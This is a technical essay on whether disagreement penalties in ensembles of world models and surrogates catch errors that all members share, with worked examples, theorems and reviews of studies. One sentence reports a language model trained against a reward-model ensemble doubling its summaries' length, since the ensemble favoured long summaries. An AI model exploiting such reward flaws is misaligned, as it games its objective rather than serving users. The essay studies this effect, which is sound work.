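Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), asked whether disagreement responds to unfamiliar inputs at all, once each member's own uncertainty is taken into account. They studied image classifiers, which give a probability $p_c$ to each class $c$, and measured uncertainty as

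$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2 .$$

This is 0 when all the probability is on one class and grows as the probability spreads out. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the members' probabilities. For each class, the average of $p_c^2$ over the members equals $\bar p_c^2$ plus the variance of $p_c$. Summing over the classes gives

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_c \mathrm{Var}(p_c)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty of a member}} .$$

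Abe and colleagues tested thirteen ensembles, ten trained on small photographs (CIFAR10) and three on larger ones (ImageNet). They compared the original test images with shifted ones, such as photographs from another source or photographs with added blur or fog. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for original and shifted images. The differences were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

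So if the members are individually confident about an unfamiliar image, they tend to disagree no more than they do on a familiar image about which they are equally confident. This is how these networks behave in practice, but the formula doesn't require it, because members could each be certain of a different class. It may not hold for world models, where each member outputs its noise estimate separately from its prediction. The experiment also didn't measure how well disagreement tracks error, only how it responds to a change in the images.

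### Results in favour of disagreement

Singh found the highest of these correlations, 0.90 over 100 steps, with the robot model RWM-U. Pooling steps from different points in a rollout can inflate the correlation, because error and disagreement may both grow with time. Singh therefore compared disagreement with a count of the steps predicted so far. Disagreement ranked the errors better, and the difference was statistically clear for every rollout length from 8 steps up.

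*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which introduced this model, also reports that disagreement closely followed the trend of the error. Li and colleagues then trained walking policies with different penalty weights. With a weight of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, and some could not walk at all. With a weight of 2 or more, they were too cautious. A weight in between worked well, so disagreement was informative enough to be useful on this task. Li and colleagues also ran a policy trained this way on a real robot.

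Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) make a general case for ensembles in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. Their method ends an imagined rollout when the uncertainty at one step, or the total accumulated so far, is too high. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

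They call uncertainty a good indicator of model error "assuming sufficient model capacity", and they assume that the ensemble is unbiased where uncertainty is low. The second assumption rules out a shared error in the region where the planner relies on the model most. The robot also retrained its model on new driving data after every round, so unlike a planner with a fixed log, it had chances to correct shared errors that its driving exposed.

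### What a rank correlation conceals

A rank correlation gives every prediction the same influence, but a planner acts on only a few of them. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and an ensemble predicts that ten different braking plans will each stop it in 30 metres. The planner adds twice the disagreement as a safety margin. All distances are in metres:

| Plan | Disagreement | Error | Distance allowed | Distance needed |
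|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5.0 | 30.2 | 35.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.7 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.9 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| G | 3.0 | 5.5 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| H | 4.0 | 7.0 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| I | 5.0 | 9.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| J | 6.5 | 12.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

The rank correlation between disagreement and error is 0.82, and the margin is large enough for nine of the ten plans. But a planner designed to brake as late as possible chooses plan A, the one plan whose margin is too small, and the car crosses the line at about 7 m/s, or 27 km/h. No positive penalty weight on disagreement changes that choice, because plan A also has the least disagreement.

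With more plans, the correlation can be even higher and the choice even worse. Spearman's correlation for $n$ plans without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between plan $i$'s two ranks. Suppose the plan with the least disagreement has the largest error of all, and the other plans are in perfect order. The first plan's ranks differ by $n-1$ and each of the others' by 1, so the squares sum to $(n-1)^2 + (n-1) = n(n-1)$, and

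$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1} .$$

This is 0.80 for 29 plans and 0.98 for 300. If all the plans scored equally well in the model, a planner with a disagreement penalty would choose the worst-predicted plan in both cases.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the disagreement, which a penalty subtracts from the reward. In RWM-U, Singh calculated how many times larger the disagreement would have to be to cover 68 per cent of the errors, as one standard deviation of a calibrated normal distribution would. The factor was 6.6 for the first step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. Because the factor grows along the rollout, a larger penalty weight can't make up for it as it could for a constant factor.

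Singh then rescaled the disagreement separately for each rollout length, which brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to its target. But over 100 steps, very large errors were still more common than the rescaled disagreement implied, with 16 per cent exceeding two standard deviations, compared with about 5 per cent in a normal distribution.

### Detecting large errors and dangerous states

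Lu and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to planning. They measured how well the ensemble standard deviation identified the imagined steps with the largest errors. For the worst 1 per cent of steps, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen bad step had a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen other step 93 per cent of the time. The average precision was only 0.25, so roughly a quarter of the steps flagged were among the worst 1 per cent, averaged across different thresholds. Flagging steps at random would give an average precision of about 0.01.

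Low precision means many false alarms, which make a planner too cautious. Missed errors are the greater danger, and neither figure shows how low the standard deviation was on the steps the alarm missed. An AUC of 0.93 is possible even if 7 per cent of the worst steps had the lowest standard deviations of all. A more useful figure would be the proportion of steps with large errors among those with little disagreement and a high predicted reward.

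Even a perfect measure of model error would not necessarily measure danger. In the obstacle-avoidance task of *Learning from World Feedback*, the correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and the robot's closeness to a collision was only 0.108. Penalising disagreement raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 per cent over 200 episodes, though chance may account for some of those 16 extra collisions. The paper attributes the rise to the penalty favouring predictable routes, some of which ran close to obstacles. A penalty based on predicted lidar distances cut the rate to 1 per cent with the same world model and planner. The paper limits its claim to tasks in which the robot can't observe everything relevant, and says that disagreement penalties give more sensible results elsewhere.

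*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring how disagreement changes with rollout depth instead of averaging it over single steps. It also recommends comparing uncertainty in unfamiliar but harmless states with uncertainty just before a safety violation. For the car, an engineer would compare disagreement on an unfamiliar, empty road with disagreement just before the car overruns a stop line. If disagreement is no higher before the overrun than on the empty road, a penalty heavy enough to prevent the overrun would also keep the car off the empty road.

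## Can a planner find errors that a disagreement penalty cannot see?

A planner acts on the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the models overrate it. A disagreement penalty lowers a plan's score only when the members' errors differ, so a search through many plans is likely to end on one that all members overrate.

### What the penalised score contains

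This argument needs a finer definition of the shared error. The average prediction of five members misses the truth partly by chance, since five other training runs would give a slightly different average. Let $c(x)$ be the error on plan $x$ that would remain in an ensemble with an unlimited number of members, and let $e_i(x)$ be what member $i$ adds to it. In this section, $c$ is the shared error and $e_i$ the individual error. If the plan's true value is $V(x)$, member $i$ predicts $V(x) + c(x) + e_i(x)$. A planner that averages the members and subtracts a penalty then maximises

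$$S(x) = V(x) + c(x) + \bar e(x) - \lambda\, u(x),$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the individual errors and $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions.

Because $c(x)$ cancels out of $u(x)$, a plan that every member overrates by 3 gets the same penalty as an equally good plan that every member underrates by 3, and so scores 6 points higher. A planner that uses the lowest of the members' predictions has the same problem, because every prediction includes $c(x)$.

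### Ten thousand equally good plans

Suppose 10,000 plans have the same true value, so any difference between their scores is error. The shared error and each member's individual error are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ensemble has five members and, for now, no penalty. The average of five individual errors has a variance of 1/5, so the error in a plan's score has a variance of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.10. The highest of 10,000 normal draws averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The winning plan's score therefore exceeds its true value by about $3.85 \times 1.10 \approx 4.2$ on average.

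With normal errors, this overestimate divides between the two sources in proportion to their variances, here 1 to 0.2. About 3.5 of the 4.2 is shared error. The same calculation for other ensemble sizes gives:

| Members | Expected overestimate | Shared part | Individual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0 |

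Adding members to the ensemble reduces the individual error in the plans' scores, which lowers the total error but makes the shared error a larger fraction of it. The ranking of the plans then depends more on the shared error.

Adding a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ changes the choice very little, and the winning plan's shared error is still about 3.4. For normal errors of equal spread, the standard deviation of the five predictions does not show whether their average is too high, so the penalty mostly adds noise to the ranking. A very large $\lambda$ would reduce the shared error further, but only because the planner would then choose the plan whose predictions agree most closely, regardless of its predicted value.

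The penalty is meant for cases where some plans are less familiar than others, so this example is not a fair test of it. Suppose instead that half of the plans are unfamiliar and have individual errors with a standard deviation of 3, while the other half are unchanged. Without protection, the planner almost always chooses an unfamiliar plan and overrates it by about 6.2, of which 4.0 is individual error and 2.2 is shared error. A stop state that blocks every unfamiliar plan reduces the overestimate to 4.0. The individual part falls to 0.7, but the shared part rises to 3.4.

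These figures depend on the example's assumptions. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so 10,000 plans may vary no more than 100 independent ones, in which case the winner's shared error is about 2.3. If the shared errors have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the winner is overrated by about 2.1, of which 0.6 is shared error. If the errors followed a distribution with more extreme values than the normal, the winner would be overrated by more. The example also assumes that shared errors are equally likely to make a plan look better or worse than it is.

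These overestimates do no harm so far, because all the plans are equally good. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, a planner with a perfect model would find a plan worth 3.85 on average. Without a penalty, the planner finds a plan worth 2.60 with five members and 2.72 with an unlimited ensemble, so removing every individual error recovers about a tenth of the loss.

### The optimizer's curse

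Decision analysts know this effect from choices between investments or projects, where the chosen option tends to do worse than expected. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

Smith and Winkler's example has three options whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall shrinks as the true values get further apart. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives a shortfall of 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1, replacing the original paper's figure of 0.22. The decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in that case, so even a choice that is usually right has an inflated estimate on average.

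The usual remedy is Bayesian: it treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards its mean, further if the estimates are noisier. This requires knowing how noisy they are, which an engineer with an ensemble may try to learn from the members' disagreement. In the last example, the scores have a variance of 2.2. From the disagreement among five members, she would estimate that 0.2 of this is noise and that the other 2.0 reflects real differences between plans. She would then multiply every score by $2.0/2.2$, which lowers the winner's from 5.7 to 5.2, but its true value is 2.6 on average. The correct factor is $1/2.2$, and finding it requires knowing the variance of the shared error.

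### Any imperfect model can be exploited

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result, which doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. It compares two transition models $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$, of which one can be a world model and the other reality. $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under $\mathcal T$. The two are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

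$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi) .$$

The definition concerns only the order of policies. The car model that overrated the brakes by 5 per cent meets it, because the model ranks braking at 23.8 metres from the line higher than braking at 25 metres, although braking at 25 metres is actually better. A model that overrated every policy by the same amount would not meet it, because the order would stay the same.

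The first result covers non-stationary policies, which may follow a different rule at each time step. On the set of all these policies, every pair of models is exploitable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof works by mixing policies. If two models rank the policies differently but never in strictly opposite order, there are two policies, A and B, that one model ranks equally while the other ranks A higher. Because the first model doesn't give every policy the same value, it ranks some policy C above some policy D. Mixing a little of C into B and a little of D into A makes the first model rank B higher, and if the amounts are small enough, the second still ranks A higher.

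Most planners that train a policy use a stationary one, which applies the same rule at all times, and the mixing argument fails for stationary policies. The second result extends the conclusion to any set of stationary policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and all the policies close enough to it. At each policy, every model has a direction of change that raises its predicted return fastest. If these directions differ between two models, some small change raises the return in one and lowers it in the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. The paper proves that if the directions agree at every policy in the subset, the two models rank all policies the same way.

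Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of policies within some $\varepsilon$ of the best also contains an open subset. But if "best" refers to real returns, choosing any policy in that set loses at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem shows that a wrong ranking exists, but not whether the error is large.

A third result therefore ignores small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. No pair of policies is then ranked in opposite order by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models, provided that the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

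$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2} .$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, which is one step's maximum reward, this safe horizon is 11 steps. A planner with $\gamma = 0.99$ has an effective horizon of 100 and would need $\delta$ to be about 0.0001. The bound is tight. The worst case is a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and has two actions. One keeps the system there, and the other has a 1 per cent chance per step of dropping it into a trap with no reward. If the model swaps the two actions, a planner using it will choose a policy with a return of about 50 over one with a return of 100.

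### What the theorem implies for an ensemble

The paper doesn't discuss ensembles, but part of its result applies to them. If a planner draws a random member at every step, as one version of PETS does, it plans in the average transition model $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathcal T_i$. This average is also a transition model, so the theorem covers it. Adding members doesn't make planning safe unless policies rank exactly the same under the average model as in reality. Adding members can lengthen the safe horizon if their errors partly cancel, which lowers $\delta$. If every member is off by 0.01 in the same way, so is the average, and the safe horizon stays at 11 steps.

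The paper proves nothing specifically about penalised objectives. Its main theorem covers any two value functions, which might include one with a penalty in its reward, but the paper draws conclusions only for changing only the transitions or only the reward. The theorem applies without extension in one extreme case, when all members are identical and wrong. Their disagreement is then zero everywhere, so the penalised objective equals the ordinary one.

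We would learn little about danger even from a complete extension of the theorem. Penalties are meant to make planners reject some plans that might turn out well. Each time a planner prefers a worse but more familiar plan, that reversal counts as exploitation under this definition. The definition doesn't distinguish a car that brakes too early from one that brakes too late. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and it gives no guarantee either way for a finite list of policies, but a sampling planner compares a finite list of action sequences.

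### Collisions that rose with the penalty

A disagreement penalty seems to fail in the obstacle-avoidance task in *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper by Zhaohui Wang. A simulated robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. At each step, the planner samples 50 ten-step action sequences and scores them by the predicted distance to the goal plus a penalty for disagreement among three networks with different random seeds. The collision rate rose from 26 per cent without the penalty to 30 per cent with a penalty weight of 1 and 34 per cent with a weight of 5.

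The penalty favoured predictable routes, some of which ran close to obstacles. Wang explains that the robot can predict a moving obstacle fairly well once it has seen it, so the networks' predictions agree near such obstacles and differ more in open areas with little data. The correlation between disagreement and danger was −0.06 close to moving obstacles and 0.21 near fixed ones.

If this explanation is correct, the networks may have agreed near the obstacles because their predictions there were right. In that case, the collisions are not evidence that the planner found an error all three networks shared. The experiment also did not compare the networks' errors with one another.

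The numbers are also less certain than they look. The paper tests the difference between the disagreement penalty and a trained collision predictor, which reached 14 per cent, but reports no test of the difference between 26 and 34 per cent. Treating the two sets of 200 episodes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08. Since both sets used the same starting positions and obstacles, a paired test could give stronger evidence of a difference. The 26 per cent figure is puzzling because, in the paper's comparison of world models, the three-network ensemble collided in 38 per cent of episodes without any penalty, and none of the other models had a rate of 26. The lidar penalty did best, but it measured distances on a map of the obstacles' current positions, which the disagreement penalty did not use. Wang's claim covers only partly observed tasks in which small changes in a plan can have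 abrupt consequences.

### Errors shared by all plans

The same paper describes a kind of shared error that doesn't harm a planner. In its second task, the planner must balance a pendulum whose damping changes unobserved from episode to episode. Wang writes the error in the predicted cost of candidate plan $k$ as $e_k = \mu + \tilde e_k$, where $\mu$ is the same for every candidate. The difference between two candidates' errors is $\tilde e_j - \tilde e_k$, so $\mu$ cancels and can't change their order. The same algebra applies to an error shared by every member of an ensemble, but there the cancellation prevents the disagreement penalty from detecting the error.

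The *common-mode ratio* $\mu^2 / \mathbb E[\tilde e^2]$ measures how much of the error is plan-wide. It was 3.1 for one world model and 6.6 for another, and above 1 for every pair of states tested. The second model's squared prediction error was 8.2 times as large as the first's, but the two led to almost the same reward (−189.7 and −187.4, $p = 0.42$). Wang takes this as support for the idea that plan-wide errors don't affect planning.

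The ratio probably explains only part of the result. At a ratio of 3.1, about 24 per cent of the squared error varies between candidates, and at 6.6, 13 per cent does. By this estimate, this varying error, which is the harmful part, was still about four times as large in the second model as in the first. The paper states its bound on ranking mistakes only informally and leaves the proof to a companion paper. Its account of the navigation task is also inconsistent. Even after training meant to improve the ranking, the model's top-ranked action was not the best one in 94 per cent of cases. Wang blames an error common to all candidates, but such an error can't change which candidate comes first.

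An ensemble's error can be common to all members, to all plans, to both or to neither. The selection argument concerns errors that all members share but that differ between plans. A physical prediction error that is the same for every plan can still produce such an error in the plans' predicted values. If every member underestimates every stopping distance by 5 metres, the ensemble still correctly values a plan that brakes 40 metres earlier than necessary, but greatly overvalues one that brakes at the last moment.

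### Molecules designed against a classifier

Offline design optimization poses the same problem without the time steps. Engineers have a fixed collection of designs, such as molecules or materials, with a measured score for each. They train a model, called a surrogate, to predict the score, then search for a new design with a high prediction. *Diversity By Design* (2025) explains that the surrogate may overestimate designs unlike those in the collection, and that optimization algorithms often exploit these overestimates. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, likewise report that optimizers frequently encounter inaccurate predictions during the search. Their method restricts the search to designs for which they expect the surrogate to be reliable.

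Ensembles are a common defence here too. Kolli (2023), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, considers an ensemble helpful against designs that "fool" a single surrogate. But Kolli finds the two simplest ways to search with one, following the members' average gradient or the gradient of the lowest prediction, suboptimal and often unstable. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review, describes ensembles whose members exchange information about samples during the search. This may correct individual errors, but the members could also learn one another's mistakes.

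A study of drug design comes closest to testing which errors a search finds. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) re-examine an experiment by Renz and colleagues, who split a set of molecules in half and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. Each classifier was a forest of decision trees. Two were trained on the first half with different random seeds, and the third was trained on the second half. Three algorithms then searched for molecules that the first classifier rated highly. The first classifier's ratings rose throughout, while those of the other two stalled at much lower values and sometimes fell.

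Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks of the first classifier and its data. Langevin and colleagues replied that the gap between the classifiers' ratings existed before the search. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close variants of them, and had all three classifiers rate the combined set. On one of the three datasets, the molecules that the first classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, received less than 0.2 from the classifier trained on the other half. The molecules found by the search were rated no lower than this initial gap would predict. The failure did not appear on tasks where the classifiers agreed better from the start.

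The optimizer's curse predicts the gap among untouched molecules, because even picking the highest-rated molecules from a fixed list favours those the first classifier overrates. So the study doesn't show that the search is harmless. Langevin and colleagues say that the algorithms may still exploit biases, and the datasets were small, with 40 to 140 active molecules each.

If a molecule exploited an error shared by all three classifiers, the other two would also rate it as good, just as a held-out ensemble member would. Good molecules would be hardest to distinguish from molecules that exploit a shared error on the same tasks where the failure disappeared. Only a laboratory test could distinguish them, and the study compares classifiers only with each other.

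The experiments that compare models in this way therefore show that searches find errors specific to individual models. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, saw that a planner that seeks out uncertainty in order to learn from it can fixate on the least accurate members of an ensemble. There is little direct evidence that a planner with a disagreement penalty moves on to the shared errors. The best indirect evidence comes from image attacks that transfer between networks, where searching against four networks produced errors in a fifth network that random noise never produced.

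### When shared errors would do little harm

One reasonable objection to the selection argument is that shared errors may be rare. Suppose that all members overrate one plan in 1,000 by 3 and have no shared error on the rest, with individual errors as before. Among 10,000 equally good plans, about ten have the flaw. The best score among the flawless plans is about 1.7 above the true value, and the best among the flawed ones about 3.7, so a flawed plan almost always wins. Rarity does protect a planner that makes a few decisions from a short list of options, since 50 candidates have only a 5 per cent chance of including a flawed plan. But a planner that draws a fresh batch of 50 at every step has a 99 per cent chance of meeting at least one within 100 steps.

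A weak search gives only limited protection when shared errors are common. In the original example with normal errors, the plan chosen from 50 candidates has an average shared error of 2.1, and the plan chosen from 10,000 has one of 3.5. Searching 200 times as many plans therefore makes the shared error only 1.7 times as large. The objection is stronger if the errors lie in small regions far from ordinary plans, which sampling seldom reaches. How shared errors are arranged in world models is an open empirical question.

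Shared errors may also make plans look worse than they are. If members never overrate a plan together and only underrate some, the planner misses good options but doesn't choose a plan that does worse than predicted. The driving model in *Dreamer-SAC* erred in this direction by predicting too many crashes, whereas the latent models that Berger and colleagues tested systematically predicted too much reward. The planner can still overrate its chosen plan if the shared errors are negative only on average. If they average −1 but still have a standard deviation of 1, the planner chooses the same plan as before and overrates it by 3.2 instead of 4.2.

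The most practical objection is that penalties work, but a planner can gain a great deal from removing individual errors while its shared errors grow. MOPO's penalty raised the score on eleven of twelve datasets, MOReL's stop state prevented collapses, and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) cites earlier evidence that ensembles of surrogates improve designs. These gains come from removing individual errors. If the true values in the example with 5,000 familiar and 5,000 unfamiliar plans have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan's true value and shared error both average about 1.9 without a stop state and 2.5 with one. Both rise because the planner cannot separate true value from shared error in the scores, and less noise makes it better at finding plans where their sum is large.

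## Can members be made to err differently?

A disagreement penalty could respond to a shared error if training changed the members so that only some of them made it. Researchers have many ways to make an ensemble more diverse, but most aim to make the average prediction more accurate. A planner needs members that disagree about plans whose outcomes nobody has recorded, and that disagree more when their predictions are wrong than when they are right.

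Disagreement alone is easy to produce. Suppose five members all predict that a car will stop in 40 metres on a wet road where it needs 50. Adding −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 metres to their predictions would raise the standard deviation from 0 to 1.4 metres. But it would raise it just as much on a dry road where the members were right. Every plan would get the same penalty for disagreement, so the planner's choice wouldn't change.

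### Different data and different architectures

Resampling a log can't add outcomes that the log doesn't contain, such as a crash when none of the recorded near-collisions ended in one. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of a program that has never received a reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere.

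Training members on separate data makes them differ. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), several language models started from the same network, and each trained on its own share of a set of mathematics problems. Their answers quickly became more diverse. Accuracy improved only marginally from two models to four and levelled off or fell slightly at eight, where each model had few samples to learn from. However, when the shares all come from one log, anything missing from that log is missing from every share.

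Mixing architectures helps a little. In a study of predictive diversity, Abe and colleagues found that mixed ensembles of image classifiers were slightly more accurate than single-architecture ensembles with equally good members. The advantage shrank with more powerful networks, which tend to disagree less. Choosing better members raised accuracy far more than mixing architectures did.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) tested ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seed did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, with win rates of 90 and 87.3 per cent on a summarization task. But even the members with different pretraining seeds shared error patterns, such as giving higher scores to long summaries, and training a language model against such an ensemble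 doubled the length of its summaries.

Recent world-model ensembles still rely largely on random starting weights. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains 128 networks for each dataset and selects the best ones with held-out data, which favours accuracy in familiar situations rather than variety in unfamiliar ones. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) trains several dynamics predictors together with value and reward networks that learn from the output of all the predictors. These shared networks learn to compensate for the errors of several predictors, which made learning more efficient, but the members could also share errors through them. Published tests of world models trained specifically to disagree appear scarce, so most of the evidence comes from classifiers and value functions.

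### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues add a source of variety that doesn't depend on the data. Each member $k$ consists of a trainable network $f_{\theta_k}$ and a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is

$$f_{\theta_k}(x) + \beta\, p_k(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts $f_{\theta_k}$ until the sum fits the data. Where there are data, the trainable networks cancel the differences between the random ones, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces them to cancel, so the members can differ.

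For linear models with normal noise, a version of this method is exact Bayesian inference. Draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from a prior with variance $\lambda$, add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each recorded outcome to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \sum_i \left( \tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta} + f_\theta)(x_i) \right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} \|\theta\|^2 \right\} .$$

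The result is a random draw from the posterior. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and even the exact posterior is only as good as its model class and prior.

In the earlier example, where no logged car towed a trailer, the scale of the prior functions would largely determine how much the members disagree, much as the scale of the random starting weights did. The engineer has to choose the prior functions' scale from what she knows about trailers, because the logs have no data on them.

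Osband and colleagues tested the method on value functions, which predict future reward, rather than on world models. In one task, a program moves down a grid of $N$ rows, and only one of $2^N$ possible policies earns a positive return. Of the 20-member ensembles they compared on grids with up to 60 rows, only those with prior functions could solve the large grids, and their learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. On a harder version of a standard task, swinging up a pole on a cart, no other method they tried earned a positive total reward. These programs seek out uncertainty to explore, whereas a penalised planner avoids it, but both need members whose predictions differ in unfamiliar situations.

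A prior function receives the same inputs as the network it accompanies, so it doesn't help when the logs omit rain. Training still fits the sum of each member's network and prior function to the logged dry stops, and the members predict the same stopping distance in the rain, whatever their prior functions are.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

Negative correlation learning, a method from the 1990s, penalises members whose errors are correlated. As Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, explain, this is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to rewarding the spread of the predictions. For squared error, the loss is

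$$L_\beta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \beta\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight on the spread. At $\beta = 0$ each member trains independently. At $\beta = 1$, by the identity of Krogh and Vedelsby, the loss is the squared error of the average prediction.

The reward has a flaw that two members are enough to show. Suppose both predict $m$, and training shifts one prediction up by $t$ and the other down by $t$. Their average squared error and their spread both rise by $t^2$, so

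$$L_\beta = (m - y)^2 + (1 - \beta)\, t^2 .$$

At $\beta = 1$, offsetting shifts in the members' predictions do not change the loss. If a car stopped in 25 metres, predictions of 20 and 30 give the same loss as two predictions of 25. When $\beta$ is above 1, the loss falls without limit as the predictions move apart. Jeffares and colleagues call these shifts learner collusion.

They found this effect in regression ensembles on four datasets. As $\beta$ approached 1, the spread grew sharply, and constant offsets typically accounted for about half of it. The members also came to depend on one another, since removing a few greatly increased the error of the rest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1 per cent of test images correctly after independent training and 62.7 per cent after training at $\beta = 1$. The damage typically appeared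 only when $\beta$ was close to 1, so a mild reward for disagreement may still be useful.

Abe and colleagues tested four such training terms on 574 ensembles of classifiers. The terms improved about three quarters of the ensembles of small networks, but they made 61 per cent of the 134 ensembles of large networks less accurate and only 10 per cent more accurate. This is because large networks already classify most images correctly and with high confidence, so their members can differ only if some of them give the correct class a lower probability. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If one drops to 0.5, the average falls to about 0.87, and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that average, rises from 0.01 to 0.14.

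Members can disagree more without harm when they predict numbers, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error instead of the usual classification loss, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. World models usually predict numbers, so encouraging diversity may not harm them as it does large classifiers. But an accurate average doesn't help a disagreement penalty if the members also come to disagree about plans that all of them had predicted correctly.

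Abe and colleagues also found that most of the images on which disagreement increased were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. A planner that penalised this additional disagreement would therefore get many false alarms. The finding doesn't prove that disagreement became a worse guide to error, because it is partly due to ordinary ensembles classifying most images correctly.

### Disagreement where the answer is unknown

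Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, reward ensemble members for disagreeing, but only on unlabelled inputs. In their example photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can get them all right by recognising either the animal or the background. In an ordinary ensemble, every member may learn to use the background, because training favours simple patterns.

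Their method, DivDis, trains several output layers, or heads, on one shared network. Every head has to fit the labelled photographs. On unlabelled photographs from the new setting, which might include cows in a desert, training pushes the heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ towards statistical independence by minimising their mutual information,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\, p(\hat y_j) \big) .$$

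The loss term that makes the heads differ is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because a head that reverses another's answer still uses the same feature. Another term keeps each head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

Labels for a few of the disputed photographs then show which head to use. On tasks where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128 labels.

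A disagreement penalty wouldn't need this last step, because the disagreement serves as the warning. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) similarly trains classifiers to develop different biases on unlabelled data and treats inputs on which they disagree as outliers. Most such methods need unlabelled examples from outside the training data, although *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without them. A planner already has such examples, because every candidate plan is an input without a recorded outcome.

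Suppose the logs in the earlier example, where every member predicted stopping distances from the wipers, also contain a wetness reading. A member that uses this reading instead of the wipers fits the logs equally well. On a plan that switches the wipers off on a wet road, it predicts 50 metres, while a member that uses the wipers predicts 25. Training that rewards disagreement on such plans could produce both kinds of member, and the penalty would then detect the exploit.

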